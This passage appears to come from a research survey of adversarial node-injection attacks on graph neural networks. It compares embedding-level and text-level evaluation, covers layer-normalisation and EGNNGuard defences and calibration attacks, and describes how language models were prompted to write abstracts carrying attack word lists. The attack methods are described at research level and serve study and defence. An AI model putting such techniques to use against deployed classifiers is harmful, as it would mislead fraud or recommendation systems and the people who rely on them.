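Lei and colleagues dropped the pair rule because nearly all word pairs, including 97% of those on Cora, already satisfied it. The rule was so permissive partly because it allowed any two words that appeared together in at least one abstract. Their vocabulary also consisted of 500 frequent words, and any two of these are likely to appear together at least once in thousands of texts.

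Nettack's test would probably have excluded very little on this vocabulary either. A word fails only if it never co-occurs with roughly half of the paper's words, where words that co-occur with few others count more. The average word on Cora co-occurs with all but about 15 of the 499 other words. A stricter test could compare how often two words co-occur with how often they would by chance.

### Abnormal lengths and layer normalisation

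An injected feature vector can also stand out by its length (norm). The length of a binary row is the square root of its word count, so a row with 30 words has length of about 5.5 and one with 100 words has length 10. On continuous features, Chen and colleagues keep each entry between the smallest and largest values in the real data, but the whole vector can still be unusually long. If the permitted range extended to three times the size of a typical GTR entry, an injected vector could be three times as long as any real one and could have three times the effect in a linear GCN.

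Layer normalisation removes differences in scale between vectors by subtracting the mean of each vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. If a network does this before mixing neighbours, an attacker gains nothing from increasing a vector's magnitude. For binary rows with 500 entries, each 1 becomes 4.0 in a 30-word text but only 2.0 in a 100-word text, so adding words weakens the effect of each.

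Lei and colleagues tested this defence on rows derived from texts that a language model had written around the attacker's chosen words. The table gives accuracy at average density, averaged over the five linking methods:

| Dataset | GCN | GCN with layer normalisation | EGNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.1% | 69.0% | 80.2% |
| CiteSeer | 49.0% | 55.9% | 71.1% |
| PubMed | 45.6% | 52.3% | 63.8% |

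They conclude that layer normalisation is less effective here than against attacks that write vectors directly, because vectors from real texts have normal lengths. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because in a separate test with GTR vectors, which all have length 1, layer normalisation still raised accuracy under attack by 8 points on Cora and 7 on PubMed, though by only 1 on CiteSeer. EGNNGuard gained less than 3 points on each dataset in that test. The attacks used the harmonious objective at full weight, and a threshold of 0.1 may also be too low for dense vectors.

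EGNNGuard's PubMed score in the table is also puzzling. When the attacker wrote the intended rows directly into the graph at the same density, EGNNGuard averaged 81.7%, 18 points higher, while the plain GCN's two scores differed by only half a point. Lei and colleagues do not explain the gap.

The harmonious objective does not address length or other statistics. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, argue that it can preserve similarity between neighbours while producing features of the wrong range or type, or an unusual distribution of links. Their attack copies these properties from real nodes. It assigns each injected node a random class and gives it that class's most frequent words, up to the average word count. For continuous features, it uses the average of the nonzero values in that class. It copies each injected node's number of links from a randomly chosen real node, capped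 at twice the average.

Lei and colleagues consider such attacks much weaker because the features are not optimised for damage. All injected nodes assigned to the same class also have identical features, so a defender could find them by searching for duplicates. Fang and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to prevent this.

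## What embedding-level success measures and why it stands in for harm

Sparsity and similarity limits restrict which vectors an attacker may use, and a separate criterion defines a successful attack. Researchers use two such criteria, and "embedding-level evaluation" can mean either.

Lei and colleagues use "embedding-level" for attacks that write feature vectors directly into the graph, so the embedding is the network's input. They count the wrong labels the victim network assigns when it classifies the altered graph. Other researchers measure displacement, the distance an attack moves the vectors that the network computes, which may be hidden representations or final class scores. In *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019) call these outputs embeddings and describe damaging their quality as the core task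 of an attack. Displacement can be large even when no label changes.

### Counting wrong labels

The usual measure is accuracy on the target nodes, the share whose predicted label matches the true one. The accuracy drop is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under attack. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) also reports accuracy, but it defines the attacker's aim as the number of nodes whose predicted label differs from the one the network gave before the attack. Suppose an attack on 1,000 nodes makes 60 correct predictions wrong and 40 wrong predictions correct. It has changed 100 predictions, but accuracy has fallen by only 2 percentage points.

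The misclassification rate is 100% minus accuracy, so it includes errors the network makes without any attack. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) uses this rate to test TIRBA, an attack that injects one node with one link for each target. TIRBA queries the victim network for its predicted probabilities and learns by trial and error which features to give the new node, guided by the average features of the class that the victim ranks second for the target.

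| Victim and dataset | No attack | Random injected node | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 19.8% | 23.7% | 63.8% |
| GCN, PubMed | 23.7% | 62.8% | 88.8% |
| GAT, PubMed | 23.6% | 63.4% | 94.0% |

Lan and Yuan describe the last figure as an attack success rate of almost 94%. But the GAT already misclassified 23.6% of the targets, and a random node raised that to 63.4%, so more than half of the 70-point rise required no optimisation. Lan and Yuan do not explain why random nodes do so much damage on PubMed. One possible cause is that the randomly generated entries are much larger than the nonzero entries in PubMed's real vectors, which average only about 0.04.

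The classification margin, here the score of the strongest rival class minus that of the correct class, gives more information than the predicted label. An attack that moves the margin from −2.0 to −0.1 has nearly succeeded, but accuracy does not change.

### Displacement without a new label

Suppose the network gives a paper a score of 2.0 for its correct class and 1.0 for the only other class. The table shows three changes to these scores:

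| Change | New scores | Euclidean displacement | Cosine similarity to the original | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (5.0, 4.0) | 4.24 | 0.98 | −1.0 | correct |
| (−3, −3) | (−1.0, −2.0) | 4.24 | −0.80 | −1.0 | correct |
| (−0.6, 0.6) | (1.4, 1.6) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.2 | wrong |

The first two changes move the scores five times as far as the third, but only the third changes the label. The label and the softmax confidence depend only on the difference between the scores. The first two changes add the same number to both scores, so the label stays the same and the confidence stays at 73%. Cosine similarity is no more reliable here, because the second change almost reverses the vector's direction without affecting the prediction.

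A small displacement is more informative than a large one because it can rule out a label change. When a node's top class score leads the next by 1.0, the shortest move that closes the gap lowers the first score and raises the second by 0.5 each, a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Any smaller displacement of the scores leaves the label unchanged. If displacement is measured in a hidden representation that a linear layer turns into scores, the threshold for each rival class is the score gap divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, so a displacement that changes the label in one network may not change it in another.

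Some papers also plot the embeddings. Lan and Yuan plot one target before and after the attack using t-SNE, a method that draws long vectors as points in the plane and is designed to keep near neighbours together. The point moves from the cluster of its true class to another cluster, which they say confirms that the attack works. The plot illustrates a successful attack on only one target, and t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably, so the misclassification rates are much better evidence.

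### An attack that maximises displacement

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) makes displacement the attacker's objective. Its attack, PEA, injects nodes whose features are all zero, so it works entirely through their edges. Each injected node still connects its neighbours to one another in two steps, which changes their outputs in a linear two-layer network. The attacker maximises the sum of the squared output changes under a limit on the sum of the squared edge weights.

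This problem has an exact solution for the linear network. Let H = XW be the papers' class scores before any mixing. Each injected node should link to the papers with weights proportional to the first eigenvector of HHᵀ, the matrix of dot products between the papers' score vectors. An attacker who doesn't know W can't compute H, so PEA instead uses the outputs Z, which it can get with a single query. It then drops the negative weights, since a defender could easily remove them.

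Kohli and Sikdar concede that this objective does not control the direction of the displacement. If the scores move but keep their order, the labels stay the same. In their experiments, larger displacements usually came with larger drops in accuracy. When the injected nodes numbered 5% of the papers, PEA lowered the linear network's accuracy on Cora by 41.6 points, while random edge weights lowered it by 33.3. At 1%, however, the random weights did slightly more damage on all three citation graphs, although PEA displaced the outputs more. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs on Cora and CiteSeer, but larger on PubMed, where random weights lowered accuracy by 7.9 points and PEA lowered it by 6.3.

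The gap is clearer when the network labels whole graphs. On two of six datasets, a larger budget did not always reduce accuracy further. Kohli and Sikdar explain that a larger shift may put more weight on the correct class. When the network predicts a number instead of a class, any shift in the output changes the prediction. But that change can reduce the error, and an attack that maximises the shift in the embeddings need not maximise the final error. With five injected nodes per graph, PEA raised the error on AQSOL, a set of 9,833 molecules, from 1.5 to 8.2, while random weights raised it to 9.7.

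One of their results also shows that an accuracy drop reveals little about the kind of failure. When the attacker could edit the normalised adjacency matrix itself, accuracy on Cora fell from 86.9% to 27.7%. The macro F1 score, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the classes, fell from 86.3% to 6.2%. The network would get these scores if it assigned every paper to one class containing 27.7% of them, since that class would have an F1 score of 43% and the other six would have 0. The PubMed scores fit the same explanation, and Kohli and Sikdar say that the predictions seem to collapse to one state. An operator would probably notice this at once, whereas an attack that misclassified a few chosen papers could reduce accuracy far less and go unnoticed.

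### Attacks on confidence

An attack can also do damage without changing any predicted label. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated network is right on about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The attacker knows the network's weights and adds or removes edges to raise or lower its confidence without changing the predicted label.

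Earlier work on images lowered confidence by reducing the gap between the two most probable classes. Dang and colleagues argue that this stops before confidence is as low as it could be. With seven classes, the gap is zero when two classes have a probability of 50% each, but the lowest possible confidence is 1/7, or 14%. They therefore push all the probabilities towards equality. Before each edit, the attack uses gradients to estimate whether the second class would overtake the first, and it favours edges that avoid this. If the label flips anyway, the attack switches to a loss that restores it. The search also keeps several candidate sets of edits at once, because the edge that lowers confidence most at one step may cause a flip at the next. They report that calibration error rises substantially while accuracy holds.

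In one example from Dang and colleagues, a fraudster links to both honest and fraudulent accounts, and the network's fraud score for the fraudster falls from 99% to 60%. The label is still "fraud", so accuracy and the misclassification rate do not change. But if the bank automatically blocks only accounts that score above, say, 90%, this one now waits for a human reviewer. Dang and colleagues argue that such attacks are dangerous partly because there is no visible drop in accuracy to prompt developers to retrain or withdraw the model, so it can stay in use.

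Their second example is weaker. A fraudster links to trusted accounts to make the network more confident in the label "legitimate", which they say increases false negatives. But their own constraint prevents the label from changing, so the network must already have labeled this fraudster legitimate. The extra confidence matters only if it stops someone from checking the case.

Both kinds of attack change the numbers on which a decision may depend. Those changes would show up in the margin or the cross-entropy loss, but not in a count of labels.

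### The benchmark protocol

Lei and colleagues took their test conditions from the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. The benchmark ranks the nodes by number of links and sets aside the 5% with the fewest and the 5% with the most, which are too easy or too hard to attack.
2. It divides the rest into three equal groups and draws test nodes from each, labelled easy, medium and hard. Test nodes make up 30% of the graph, training nodes 60% and validation nodes 10%.
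3. The defender trains a network on a clean graph without the test nodes and may use any defence.
4. The attacker sees the whole graph, including the test nodes but not their labels, and does not know the victim or its defence. The attacker may send the victim a limited number of queries.
5. In the injection version, the attacker adds a limited number of nodes with a limited number of links each. Every feature must stay within a fixed range.
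6. The trained victim classifies the test nodes in the altered graph.

This setting is inductive, meaning the network must classify nodes it did not see in training. Zheng and colleagues chose it because a 2020 competition had let defenders see the test nodes in advance, so a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and recognise every injected one. The attack is an evasion attack, made after an organisation has trained and deployed its model in secret, which they consider the most common real case.

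The benchmark tests each attack on many defended networks and reports several averages. The main average weights each defence by 1/i², where i is its rank from most to least robust. With ten defences, the most robust one receives 65% of the weight, so defeating weak networks adds little to an attack's score.

On the benchmark's largest graph, with 659,574 nodes, the ten most robust networks averaged 66.7% accuracy without an attack and 65.9% under FGSM. PGD did nearly identical damage, and random injection did slightly more, lowering accuracy to 65.8%. TDGIA, which also searches for weak points where it can attach its nodes, lowered it to 60.8%. FGSM's optimised features therefore gave no measurable advantage over random injection against these networks.

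The damage also depended on the target nodes. TDGIA lowered average accuracy from 59.1% to 52.4% on the easy nodes, which have the fewest links, but only from 73.7% to 73.2% on the hard nodes.

The benchmark supplies features as continuous numbers. Its version of Cora has 302 feature columns, rescaled to between −0.94 and 0.94. The attacker may choose any values within the permitted range, even if no text would produce them. Lei and colleagues kept the benchmark's split, evasion setting and limits on nodes and links, but dropped the range limit because their attacks had to produce real texts.

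### Why researchers score vectors

One reason for testing attacks at the embedding level, given by Zheng and colleagues, is to make results comparable. Earlier studies used different datasets, splits and attack limits, so a larger accuracy drop in one paper did not necessarily mean a stronger attack. If all researchers write vectors into the same graph, the choice of encoder no longer adds to the differences.

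Chang and colleagues explain why an attacker might target the quality of a network's outputs instead of the labels. Their attacker sees the graph and the features but no labels, predictions or weights, so it cannot compute the victim's loss. They replace the loss with a measure based on the assumption that useful outputs vary along only a few main directions. The attacker edits edges so that more of the signal lies outside those directions. Kohli and Sikdar give a different reason: some systems pass a network's node vectors on to other components. An attacker may not know what the next component does, but can still try to change what it receives.

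These papers do not give other reasons for the practice, but two are easy to infer. Cora and the other common datasets long came as ready-made vectors, so scoring texts would have required collecting them first. FGSM also needs the gradient of the network's loss with respect to its input, which exists for numerical features but not for discrete word choices, so it cannot be run directly on sentences.

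The standard datasets also offer no more direct measure of harm than the number of wrong labels. Cora, a citation graph, records each paper's topic but not whether anyone used it to make a decision or lost anything when it was wrong. Counting wrong labels is reasonable with such data, but the count is a proxy for unmeasured harm.

### From a wrong label to harm

Warnings about graph attacks often concern deployed systems. Chang and colleagues, for example, suggest that social bots with carefully chosen connections could make a recommendation system give wrong recommendations. An embedding-level experiment shows that a certain vector, once in the graph, makes the network give a wrong label. An argument from there to harm needs five further premises:

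1. A real object, such as a text or a customer record, has the attacking vector.
2. The defender's encoder produces that vector from the object.
3. The attacker can place the object in the graph, with the required links, without the defender filtering it out.
4. The defender relies on the network's label.
5. A wrong label costs someone something.

The first premise fails for some vectors. GTR gives every text a vector of length 1, so no text has a vector of length 3. A binary row of 30 words always matches some text, even if that text is only a list of the words. The next section takes up the harder question of whether the attacker can write a text that a reader would accept.

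The second premise is separate because the same text may produce the attacking vector with the attacker's encoder and a different vector with the defender's. Lei and colleagues point out that embedding-level tests implicitly assume the attacker and defender share an encoder, which may favour the attacker. Evidence on this premise and the next three is discussed later, alongside the defender's choice of encoder and classifier.

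The third premise covers the links as well as the object. Links are easy to create in a citation graph that ignores direction, because the author of a fake paper can link it to 20 others by citing them. They would be harder to create in a network where both sides must accept a connection. The object must also pass any filter, including the similarity checks described in the previous section.

The last two premises are about the organisation that runs the network. If a librarian checks every paper's topic by hand, a wrong label may add a minute of work. If a bank freezes accounts automatically, a wrong label can leave an innocent customer without money. The drop in accuracy does not reflect this difference, and it can be larger for the less harmful attack. Suppose 10 of 1,000 accounts are fraudulent and an attack hides five of them. Accuracy falls by only half a point, but half of the fraudulent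 accounts go undetected. An attack that mislabels 200 of 1,000 archived papers lowers accuracy by 20 points and may harm nobody.

Even if each premise is likely, all five together may not be. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but if, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five held would be 33%. But the first two premises need not hold exactly. In a linear GCN, leaving one word out of a 30-word row removes only that word's contribution to the margin, so a text with most of the required words may still flip the label.

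An attack can also cause harm without producing a wrong label. In the fraud example of Dang and colleagues, the harm came from a changed confidence score. An embedding-level test that counts wrong labels can therefore overstate the danger if one of the premises fails, or understate it if the defender acts on something other than the label.

### When the score is an upper bound

Text-level attacks face restrictions that embedding-level attacks do not, so it is tempting to treat embedding-level damage as the worst that a text could do. Let D(x) be the number of errors the victim makes when the attacker injects the feature vectors x, and let E(t) be the vectors that the encoder produces from the texts t. If the embedding-level attacker may use every E(t) that the text-level attacker could produce, then

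max D(x) over the allowed vectors ≥ max D(E(t)) over the allowed texts.

The inequality holds because the search on the left includes every option on the right, so its best result can't be worse for the attacker. It requires both sides to use the same encoder, victim and graph structure. It also compares the best possible attacks, which experiments rarely find.

Suppose an attacker may add one word and uses a surrogate model to estimate how much each word would raise the victim's margin. The estimates are 0.6 for word A and 0.5 for word B, but the true increases are 0.1 and 0.4. An embedding-level attacker chooses A and raises the margin by 0.1. A text-level attacker who cannot fit A into a sentence uses B and raises it by 0.4. The text-level attack does more damage, even though the embedding-level attacker could also have chosen B.

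The inequality can also fail if a sparsity budget excludes vectors that real texts produce. If the budget is 30 words but the language model adds 20 other vocabulary words while writing the text, the resulting row has 50 words, more than the embedding-level attacker was allowed. The comparison also fails if the writer may choose different links, or if the defender switches to another encoder or classifier after the embedding-level test.

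In some of Lei and colleagues' results, embedding-level attacks did more damage than generated texts, as expected. With GTR vectors on Cora, the strongest embedding-level attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 87.2% to 31.1%. When they used a language model to turn optimised vectors into texts and then encoded those texts again, the lowest accuracy was 65.8%. Against EGNNGuard on PubMed, however, the generated texts did more damage than the optimised vectors. The encoder was the same, so either those vectors were far from optimal or the texts produced vectors outside the budget.

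A failed embedding-level attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. One search found little damage, but the upper bound depends on the most damaging vector any search could find.

Even where the inequality holds, it does not show which attack does the most harm. The harmonious objective weakens attacks at the embedding level, where the vectors are written directly into the graph. But when Lei and colleagues added it to one linking method on Cora, the recovered texts did more damage. The GCN's accuracy on them was 65.8%, compared with 71.4% without the objective.

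## Turning an adversarial embedding into text

An embedding-level attack can succeed with a vector that no text produces. Lei and colleagues used three attack designs to test how much of the damage remains when the attacker has to submit text. The inversion-based attack optimises a dense vector and searches for a text that matches it. The prompt-only attack prompts a language model for misleading papers without computing a target vector. The word-frequency attack optimises a binary row and has a language model write an abstract around its words. All three used the same five linking methods and the same limits on injected nodes and links as the embedding-level tests.

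### The small region that real texts occupy

Embedding-level attacks on dense vectors usually keep each entry between the smallest and largest values in the real data. For GTR vectors, this allows any point in a 768-dimensional box. But every GTR vector has length 1, so the embeddings of real texts lie on the surface of a sphere, which has zero volume. Lei and colleagues call the small part of this surface that readable texts occupy the interpretable region. They note that this region is hard to define precisely, so an attacker cannot simply project a vector onto it.

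A vector picked at random from the sphere almost certainly has no close match among short texts, as a rough count shows. GTR builds on T5, whose vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the inversion model in these experiments writes at most 32 tokens. That allows about 10¹⁴⁴ sequences, most of them gibberish. In 768 dimensions, the vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to a given text's vector make up less than one part in 10²⁷⁶ of the sphere. Even if the regions around all the sequences did not overlap, together they would cover less than one part in 10¹³² of it.

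This limit is looser for longer texts, since 128 tokens allow more than 10⁵⁷⁰ sequences. Attack vectors are also not random, so we can't tell from the count whether a particular vector has a matching text.

A text can still work in an attack if its embedding only loosely matches the intended vector. In a linear GCN, an injected vector x changes the target's margin in proportion to x · d, where d is the class-weight difference. If the intended vector points along d, a text whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with it has 67% of the intended effect, and one with a similarity of 0.14 has 14%. Even the weaker effect may be enough to change the predicted class of a paper with a small margin.

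### Inverting dense vectors

The inversion-based attack optimises the injected vectors with PGD and rescales each one to length 1 after every step. Lei and colleagues also tried removing the part of the gradient that points off the unit sphere before each step, but saw no significant advantage. A vector of length 1 is not necessarily near the embedding of any text, so they ran the attack both with and without the harmonious objective, which pulls injected vectors towards those of their neighbours.

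*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) defines text embedding inversion as generating a text approximately equal to the one that produced a given vector. Lei and colleagues used Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). In Vec2Text, one model writes a first guess from the target vector alone. A second model receives the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a corrected text. Lei and colleagues repeated the correction 20 times.

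Vec2Text works well on the vectors of real texts, but an attack vector has no original text to recover. The method's strongest reported setting recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). For GTR vectors of Wikipedia passages, Morris and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the original and recovered vectors after one correction.

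The table shows Lei and colleagues' results for a GCN that takes GTR vectors as input. Each range covers the five linking methods, and "objective" means the harmonious objective.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 87.2% | 75.9% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy under the best vector attack | 31.1% | 21.5% | 38.3% |
| Cosine similarity, no objective | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
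| Accuracy under inverted text, no objective | 71.4–76.7% | 66.2–69.7% | 59.0–69.8% |
| Cosine similarity, with objective | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy under inverted text, with objective | 65.7–74.6% | 64.8–71.9% | 58.6–76.2% |

Without the objective, the recovered texts had little to do with the intended vectors. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.06 on PubMed is close to chance. The objective raised the similarity considerably, but on Cora the most damaging text still cost the GCN only 21.5 points of accuracy, compared with 56.1 for the best vector attack. (In the first version of the paper, Lei and colleagues gave the Cora similarity as 0.76, and some of the accuracies also changed.)

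A closer match to the intended vectors did not always do more damage. On PubMed, the objective raised the similarity from 0.06 to 0.59, but average accuracy under attack also rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.4%. Without the objective, the texts barely resembled the intended vectors but still lowered accuracy by 24 points, so most of the damage probably came from the links and from how unusual the garbled texts were.

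Giving the objective more weight eventually weakened the attack. With one linking method on Cora, accuracy under inverted text rose from 65.8% at the default weight to 67.8% at three times that weight and 77.3% at five times. On CiteSeer, the same method was most damaging at three times the default weight. A heavier weight brings the vectors closer to real texts, but also makes them more like their neighbours, which limits how harmful their features can be.

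Lei and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to the average uncertainty of choosing each token from 100 equally likely ones. Using GPT-2 and cutting every text to 32 tokens, they found a perplexity of 110 for real Cora texts. Inverted texts scored 624 without the objective and 547 with it. The samples without the objective contain fragments about album liner notes. Those with it use more academic vocabulary but make no more sense, as in "local information representation systems that support multicluster connections".

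Vec2Text may also struggle with even slightly abnormal vectors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports that it becomes less effective when someone adds random noise to a real text's vector, and presents an inverter that still works when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry. In a 768-entry vector of length 1, noise of that size leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the original. Attack vectors are probably much further from the vector of any real text. A more tolerant inverter might find better matches for them, but only where a matching text exists.

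### Text written without a target vector

For the prompt-only attack, Lei and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the injected papers and then chose their links. They tried three kinds of request: a paper unlike the injected node's neighbours but within one of the dataset's classes, a paper from an unrelated field such as history or sport, and a paper that could belong to every class at once. GPT-3.5 produced fluent abstracts, including one on martial arts in Japanese history. On Cora, texts from the three requests had perplexities of 14, 18 and 21.

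These texts lowered the GCN's accuracy much less than the vectors did. Across all requests and linking methods, accuracy was 80.8–86.2% on Cora, 70.8–75.5% on CiteSeer and 75.4–86.2% on PubMed. The largest drop on Cora was 6.4 points, less than a third of the largest drop from inverted text.

The margin formula suggests why. A paper about martial arts may lie far from every machine-learning class, but it changes a label only if its vector favours a particular rival class over the correct one. If x · d is close to 0, the paper has little effect on the margin. In a paper that mentions every class, the features that favour the correct class partly cancel those that favour its rivals. The language model had no information about d, so it could not tailor the text to that direction.

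Prompting can still be effective. In *Navigating the Black Box*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several drafts and chose the one least similar to the target and its important neighbours. On one of two product graphs, this outperformed both vector attacks they tested.

The generated texts have a perplexity of 14 on Cora, where real texts score 110. This means they are more predictable than real texts, but not necessarily better papers. Old abstracts written by people can have high perplexity because of unusual titles, symbols or formatting errors. A defender who looks for abnormal perplexity could flag unusually predictable text as well as garbled text.

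### Why a bag of words is easier to turn into text

Binary bag-of-words vectors avoid most of the inversion problem because each entry has a known meaning. Suppose the attack requires the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) with the six-word vocabulary from the first section (*neural, network, genetic, protein, policy, reward*). The title "Genetic influences on reward seeking in mice" produces this row, and so does "Genetic search for reward functions". Adding words outside the vocabulary wouldn't change the row, but adding "policy" would.

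The language model has a list of words to include and a longer list to avoid. If the vocabulary has 500 words and the node's feature row marks 30 of them as present, the text must contain all 30 and none of the other 470. A bare list of the 30 words would meet this requirement, so the remaining difficulty is making the text read like an abstract.

Lei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the required words, because the model would have trouble following a list of hundreds of prohibited ones. With the open model Llama 3 8B, they could also block prohibited words during generation. After each draft, they calculated the use rate, the share of required words that appeared, and asked the model to add the missing ones. They allowed three rounds and kept the draft with the highest use rate. They also limited the length, since a text with no limit could easily include every required word.

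Lei and colleagues' formula for blocking words seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies a prohibited token's score by 0 before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. But a token with a score of 0 can still have a substantial probability, and if its original score was negative, the change makes it more likely. Removing the token requires a score of minus infinity. The code may do this correctly, because they report that attacks with the block generally did more damage than attacks without it.

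At average density, converting the embeddings to text weakened the attack very little. Averaged over the five linking methods, Llama's texts left the GCN's accuracy within 0.7 points of the vector attack's result on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. GPT-3.5's texts were 1.2 to 3.5 points less effective. On ogbn-arxiv, the strongest vector attack cut accuracy from 71.87% to 53.34%, while Llama's texts cut it to 53.95% and GPT-3.5's to 55.38%.

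On Cora, GPT-3.5 used 84% of the required words, leaving out about 5 of the 30 in a typical text. Accuracy was still only 1.2 points higher than under the vector attack, which fits the linear formula.

The table compares the perplexities of the three designs. For the word-frequency attack, it uses texts written at average density.

| Text | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 110 | 67 | 31 |
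| Inverted, no objective | 624 | 705 | 503 |
| Inverted, with objective | 547 | 380 | 348 |
| Prompt-only, unlike neighbours | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Prompt-only, unrelated field | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Word-frequency, GPT-3.5 | 54 | 61 | 46 |
| Word-frequency, Llama | 90 | 86 | 56 |

The word-frequency texts fall in a plausible range, although Llama's are harder to predict than real abstracts on CiteSeer and PubMed. But the test covers only the first 32 tokens, which is little more than a title and an opening phrase. A model that runs short of natural places for the required words may force them in later, where this test would not detect them. The full samples do look odd towards the end. One lists "trees, lines, and vector objects" as examples of visual sequences, and another has a placeholder where a percentage should be. Lei and colleagues report no test with human readers.

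Even a convincing abstract may make little sense alongside the papers it links to. *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the plausibility of each link in attacked versions of Cora. Graphs altered by existing attacks had substantially more low-plausibility links than the original graph.

### The sparsity budget as a limit on writing

Raising S from 0.06 to 0.20 only fills more entries in a vector, but a writer has to fit the extra words into the same length limit. Lei and colleagues set that limit for Cora at about 300 words, two standard deviations above the average. Thirty required words take up at least a tenth of such a text, and 100 take up at least a third. The vocabulary also excludes common function words such as "the" and "of", so the writer has to fit those in as well.

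The table shows what happened on Cora. Accuracy is that of a GCN, averaged over the five linking methods.

| Required words | GPT-3.5 use rate | Required words used | Accuracy, vectors | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 text | Accuracy, Llama text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (S = 0.06) | 84% | 25 | 46.5% | 47.7% | 47.1% |
| 50 (S = 0.10) | 81% | 40 | 40.3% | 43.3% | 41.6% |
| 75 (S = 0.15) | 66% | 50 | 37.2% | 44.5% | 40.9% |
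| 100 (S = 0.20) | 53% | 53 | 36.7% | 47.1% | 45.8% |

Multiplying the use rate by the number of required words gives the number of those words GPT-3.5 used, which levelled off at about 50. On CiteSeer, it used 26, 40, 49 and 53 words at the same four budgets, nearly the same as on Cora. The use rate therefore fell mostly because the list grew, while the model kept including about as many words as it could.

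The vector attack did more damage with each increase in S, but GPT-3.5's texts did the most damage at S = 0.10 on both Cora and CiteSeer and then weakened. Llama's texts did slightly more damage at 0.15 than at 0.10, by 0.7 points on Cora and 0.5 on CiteSeer, before they also weakened. Lei and colleagues place the peak for these two datasets at around 10%, which is accurate for GPT-3.5 but slightly low for Llama.

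A limit on the number of words would explain why damage stops growing, but not why it falls. At S = 0.20, GPT-3.5 included more required words than at 0.10, yet accuracy under attack was almost 4 points higher, probably because GPT-3.5 determined which words were left out. If the gradient attack adds the most useful words first, a list of 50 contains mainly strong words, and GPT-3.5 used 40 of the 50. It used 53 words from a list of 100, but if it selected them without regard to their value, only about 26 would come from the stronger half.

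Lei and colleagues suggest that language models tend to use the required words that are easiest to fit in. This agrees with the perplexities on Cora, which fell from 54 to 36 as the budget grew. The texts became more natural because GPT-3.5 left out more of the required words. Nothing prevented it from adding vocabulary words that were not requested, which may also have weakened the attack.

ATDGIA, the linking method that did the most damage with vectors, also lost the most effectiveness when the attacker had to write text. With its links on Cora, vectors lowered accuracy to 34.1% at S = 0.06 and 21.2% at S = 0.20. GPT-3.5's texts lowered it to 36.0% and only 47.8% at the same budgets, so the gap grew from about 2 points to almost 27.

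Requiring the text to stay on one of the dataset's topics made the task harder. With this requirement, GPT-3.5's use rate on Cora was 82% at S = 0.06 and 45% at S = 0.20. Its texts had lower perplexity than those written without the requirement but were less effective as attacks. On PubMed, GPT-3.5 failed to produce meaningful texts at S = 0.15 and above.

An attacker can, however, choose a budget that the language model can handle. With the most effective budget for each, and averaged over the linking methods, Llama's texts lowered accuracy to 40.9% on Cora, 42.5% on CiteSeer and 44.7% on PubMed, while the vector attacks lowered it to 36.7%, 39.2% and 43.5%. Having to write text therefore weakened the attack by only about 1 to 4 points. Giving the model a list of words ranked by importance might narrow this gap further.

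### Whether newer language models would write more of the words

These use rates are for a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023 and a small Llama model from 2024. Later studies have measured related skills. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed a single instruction to include keywords 98% of the time. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B avoided prohibited keywords 82% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so more than 99% of the time. An attacker with a newer closed model might therefore not need to block words during generation, although a list of 470 words is a much harder test.

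The evidence on longer lists is less direct. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a set of rules, each for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. If working words into an abstract is about as hard as replacing them, the 30-word lists are feasible and the 100-word lists are far too long.

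The wording of the instruction can also matter. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), six models used a required keyword exactly once in 77.4% of cases when the instruction was positive, and less often when it was phrased as something to avoid. Most failures were omissions, which would lower the use rate. Repeating a word would not change a binary row.

None of these four studies repeated the use-rate experiment, and the models they tested are no longer the strongest. Two later papers reran the word-frequency attack. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues with GPT-4o mini, the attack fooled a GCN on only 8.5% to 20.0% of the targets. But the attacker had few labels, and the GCN's inputs were BERT vectors instead of word counts, so the low rates are weak evidence about the writing. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) reports a drop from 85.5% to 83.9% for a GCN with TF-IDF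 inputs, but it doesn't report use rates.

Better models would probably raise the peak and move it to a larger budget, but part of the limit would remain because it comes from the vocabulary and the length of an abstract. At S = 0.20, even a perfect writer's abstracts would be denser than any real abstract in Cora.

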